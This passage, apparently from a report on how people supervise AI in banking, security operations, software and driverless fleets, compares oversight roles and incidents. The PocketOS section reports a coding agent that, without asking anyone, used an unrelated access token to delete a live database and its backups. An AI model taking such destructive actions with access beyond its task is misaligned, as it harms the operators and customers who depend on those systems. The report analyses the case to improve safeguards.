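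Under this framework, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, change or halt what an AI system does, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. Capacity is a useful addition to the 2011 list, because a clerk who knows the business and has the authority to reject payments still can't evaluate them properly with 600 to approve in a morning.

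The OCC also recognises that testing a model once before launch may not be enough. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and its supplier can change it without the bank noticing. An agent can also do something harmful while running without technical faults. Banks therefore need ways to limit an agent's speed and permissions and to suspend it.

Bank examiners can sort uses of AI into four levels of risk. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors they consider, including how serious and reversible a decision is and how independently the system acts. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple program that can send money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal notes. Banks that follow this logic would assign their best supervisors to the AI systems with the most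 power, even if other systems are harder to understand.

The framework also suggests an inventory that links each use of AI to an owner, its permissions and its monitoring, as Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains. In October, regulators were already asking how banks limit agents, track their decisions and shut them down, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

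One specialist can validate a credit model, but validating an agent takes a team. If the agent tells customers about fees, for example, a validator can design the sample and calculate the error rate, but someone who knows the bank's products has to decide which answers were wrong. A security engineer also has to check what the agent could do if a customer tricked it.

### Software and IT operations

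Software has no equivalent of the bar association or the bank examiner. Companies mostly set their own rules for who may approve code or work on a live system, and people learn the job from colleagues and from past failures. In three recent cases, people gave the AI very different amounts of power.

#### Security analysts at eSentire

Analysts in a security operations centre investigate alerts about possible cyberattacks, many of which are false alarms. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) reports on 45 analysts at the security company eSentire who could consult GPT-4 during their normal work. The analysts sent it 3,090 queries over ten months.

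Security analysts asked AI for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious, in only 4% of requests, according to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a news release from the Australian research agency that analysed the data. They mostly wanted help understanding technical data or writing, and made the decision themselves. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, reports that 31% of queries were about understanding, analysing or generating commands and 22% were about writing or editing text.

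Asking an AI what a command does, rather than asking for a verdict, looks like a good way to use an AI that makes mistakes. The analyst can compare the explanation with the rest of the evidence, whereas a verdict is hard to check and easy to accept. Asking for explanations also keeps the analyst in practice.

However, as the survey points out, the study didn't measure whether the analysts caught more attacks or made fewer mistakes. The analysts also didn't use GPT-4 much. They averaged about seven queries each per month, and 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations. They may have asked for few verdicts because the chatbot had no access to the customer's network, and so had little basis for giving one.

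*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study in which 18 analysts worked with AI summaries of 50 real security incidents. Summaries written by the AI alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors, while those written by analysts and AI together could save effort and were easier to read. Checking summaries requires domain expertise because an analyst has to know the incident to notice a missing detail.

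*It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes how researchers built an AI agent for a security centre while working there as analysts. This is an unusual but promising way to train AI specialists, because earlier field studies found that security work depends heavily on unwritten knowledge. Developers who spend a month closing false alarms can learn some of it, such as which alarms the agent should never close.

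#### The rewrite of Bun

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs and builds JavaScript software, and wrote it in the programming language Zig. In 2026 he had Claude translate about 535,000 lines of it into another language, Rust. The translation took 11 days, with one engineer supervising (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

At a brisk 500 lines an hour and ten hours a day, one person could review only about 10% of the code in 11 days, so Sumner had to supervise the process instead of checking every line. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, this supervision included trial runs and adversarial review, in which AI reviewers look for faults in other AI output.

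The task was unusually easy to check for its size because the new program could be compared with the old one. If the Zig and Rust versions respond differently to the same input, something has probably gone wrong, and a computer can make that comparison thousands of times. A company that asks an agent to write a new payroll system has no earlier version to compare it with.

Sumner was also an exceptional supervisor, with five years' experience of Bun's code and a clear idea of its weaknesses, including the crashes and memory bugs that prompted the rewrite. The case fits the finding that people who understand a task get more out of an agent, but it doesn't show that any single engineer could supervise a project of this size.

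The result seems to work. In July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which suggests that the new version was already running on very many computers. Still, software can run well for months before someone finds a serious flaw. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and Sumner works there, so the main account of this success comes from the company that sells the AI.

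Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is more critical. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he wrote that Sumner used to move fast and take on problems before he was ready for them, which led to mediocre engineering but a lot of learning. Kelley has an interest in Zig's reputation, and he was judging Sumner's earlier habits rather than the new code. But his criticism raises a fair worry about who will understand the Rust version if its supervisor never read most of it.

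A company in that position also depends on continued access to a capable model. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely recalls meeting Sumner when US export controls had made the model used for the rewrite unavailable. If a serious bug appeared at such a time, people would have to find it in code that an AI wrote.

#### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database and the backups stored with it, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026).

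The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system that engineers use for tests. It ran into a problem with its login details and, without asking anyone, decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent searched the code and found an access token, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. The token's permissions were broad enough to delete the volume.

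An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds, which led to a 30-hour outage (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). Some of PocketOS's customers can't operate without its software. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane blamed the agent, Railway and an industry that promotes AI safety faster than it delivers it.

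Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway already had a feature that delayed deletions, but requests sent by programs, including the agent's, bypassed it. Railway has since fixed this.

More skill at spotting AI errors would hardly have helped once the agent had started. A supervisor had nine seconds to notice the command, understand that it affected real customers and stop it. The useful decisions came earlier, and none of them required knowledge of how language models work:

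- An engineer could have given the token permission to do only the job it was for.
- PocketOS could have kept a backup with another company, under a different password.
- Railway could have applied its delay to every deletion.

These are ordinary precautions in IT operations, and they also protect against mistakes by tired employees. AI expertise adds a reason to take them more seriously, since someone who knows how agents behave expects an agent to search for a way around an obstacle and to use any password it finds. A company can check its exposure in an afternoon by listing everything each agent's passwords could delete, and then trying to restore one system from its backup.

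### Driverless fleets

People who supervise driverless taxis work in an office. At Waymo, the largest US operator, software stays in control of the car but can send remote staff a question, such as whether a lane is closed. The staff look at the car's camera feeds and answer or suggest a route, and the software determines how to use the advice. Other employees go to stuck cars, and engineers study patterns across the fleet.

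Remote staff need a driver's knowledge of traffic law, road works and police signals. They also need to know what the car can perceive and how it will interpret their answer. California has required companies that test driverless cars to train their remote operators, certify that each has completed the training, and use people with the right driving licence. A licence is a reasonable test of domain expertise, but the company's own training has to cover working with the AI.

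The number of staff matters as well as their skill. Suppose 70 people support 3,000 cars, each car sends one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. That is 25 hours of work every hour, and the staff can do up to 70. If every car sends three requests an hour, the work rises to 75 hours and a queue forms. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights. Many of Waymo's cars requested confirmation at about the same time, and the delays left some of them blocking streets.

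In November 2026, several Waymo cars entered a freeway section closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to a Fortune report that month. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo says that there were no injuries or collisions.

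A remote supervisor can do little if the car doesn't detect that it needs help, for example because it has classified a closed lane as open. Even if the car does request help, a quick answer might take ten seconds, in which time a car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers about 290 metres. On a city street the car can usually stop and wait, but stopping on a freeway is itself dangerous. Fortune's report doesn't establish what Waymo's remote staff saw or did, so it doesn't show that they were badly trained.

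Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Even with that average, the cars can still handle a rare situation badly, such as a closed freeway. The effective response came from people who could take all the cars off freeways at once while keeping the service running on city streets, where Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week. The company and the state limited where the AI could work, as a hospital does when it stops using a CT tool on patients who have just had surgery.

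To prevent a repeat, Waymo's engineers need people who know how crews and police close a freeway, including the improvised closures that no manual describes. A highway patrol officer could probably list a dozen of these in an hour. The engineers could then simulate those closures to test the cars before returning them to the freeway.

### General AI governance certificates

Few jobs in these five sectors require a general qualification in AI, but people who want to supervise AI can now choose from several. The best known is probably the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Its multiple-choice exam covers how AI works, the laws and standards that apply to it, and how organisations should govern its development and use. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, has a certificate in AI auditing for people who already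 hold an audit qualification.

Such exams test whether someone knows what a risk assessment should contain or what the law requires of a deployer. This knowledge is useful to a compliance officer or to whoever keeps a bank's inventory of AI systems. But the exams don't require candidates to find a bleed that an AI system missed, a citation it invented or an access token with too many permissions.

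No published study seems to have tested whether certificate holders supervise AI better than other people. The closest evidence, from the study of trainees on a US Navy robotics programme, is discouraging but very weak. Questions about situations at work predicted practical performance better than a general AI literacy test did, but only ten trainees had scores on all the measures.

An employer could test the course and exam fairly by paying for a random half of the interested staff to take them, then giving everyone the same set of outputs with planted errors. If the share of errors caught typically varies by 15 percentage points from person to person, the employer would need about 36 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point benefit. Few employers have that many supervisors in one job, but a professional association with thousands of members could easily run this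 test.

Until someone does, employers should treat these certificates as evidence that a person knows the vocabulary and the rules. An uncertified lawyer who opens every cited case supervises legal drafts better than a certified lawyer who doesn't.

### Roles that recur

The five sectors divide the work in similar ways, although their rules differ a great deal.

| Sector | Who judges single cases | Who watches the whole system | Where the standard comes from | Documented case |
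| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals | The clinician using the tool | A local group of clinicians and analysts | Voluntary guidance and certification from the Joint Commission, and medical device rules | The share of patients setting off sepsis alerts more than doubled in 2020 |
| Law firms | The lawyer who signs | Partners and managers | Conduct rules, ABA Formal Opinion 512 and court rules | 2,184 court cases involving invented material by October 2026 |
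| Banks | Loan officers and other users | Independent validators | The 2026 model guidance, and the OCC's framework for examiners | JPMorgan's flawed risk model in 2012 |
| Software and IT | The engineer or analyst using the AI | Operations staff who control access and backups | Mostly company policy | The Bun rewrite and the PocketOS deletion |
| Driverless fleets | Remote staff | Safety engineers | State permits and rules | Waymo's freeway ban in November 2026 |

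Four roles recur in some form. One is the accountable owner, who decides whether the organisation uses a system, sets its limits and can switch it off. At a bank this may be the head of a lending business. The owner needs authority above all, but also enough knowledge of the work to understand the consequences of a failure and enough AI literacy to question what the specialists report.

Domain reviewers, such as radiologists, lawyers and security analysts, judge individual outputs. This role requires the most domain expertise, along with practice on real mistakes the tool has made.

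The system monitor tracks error rates, overrides, data changes and agent permissions. The role usually goes to an analyst in a hospital and to an operations engineer in a software company. The monitor needs AI expertise but depends on reviewers to label errors.

The independent validator tests the system before launch and at intervals afterwards. The validator should be someone who didn't build the system and doesn't gain from its use. Banks have had this role for decades, while law firms and software companies often have nobody in it. A forward deployed engineer who built a customer's agent can explain how it works, but shouldn't certify that it is safe.

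A small organisation can combine some of these roles. At the parts manufacturer, the head of customer service could own the complaints agent, and the employee with ten years' experience could review its letters. An IT engineer could monitor the agent's error rate and permissions for a few hours a week. For validation, the company could hire an outsider for three days twice a year to test the agent on old complaints and try to make it exceed its €200 limit. If it can't afford that, it could ask an engineer from another department, as long as that engineer can report a problem to someone other than the head of customer service.
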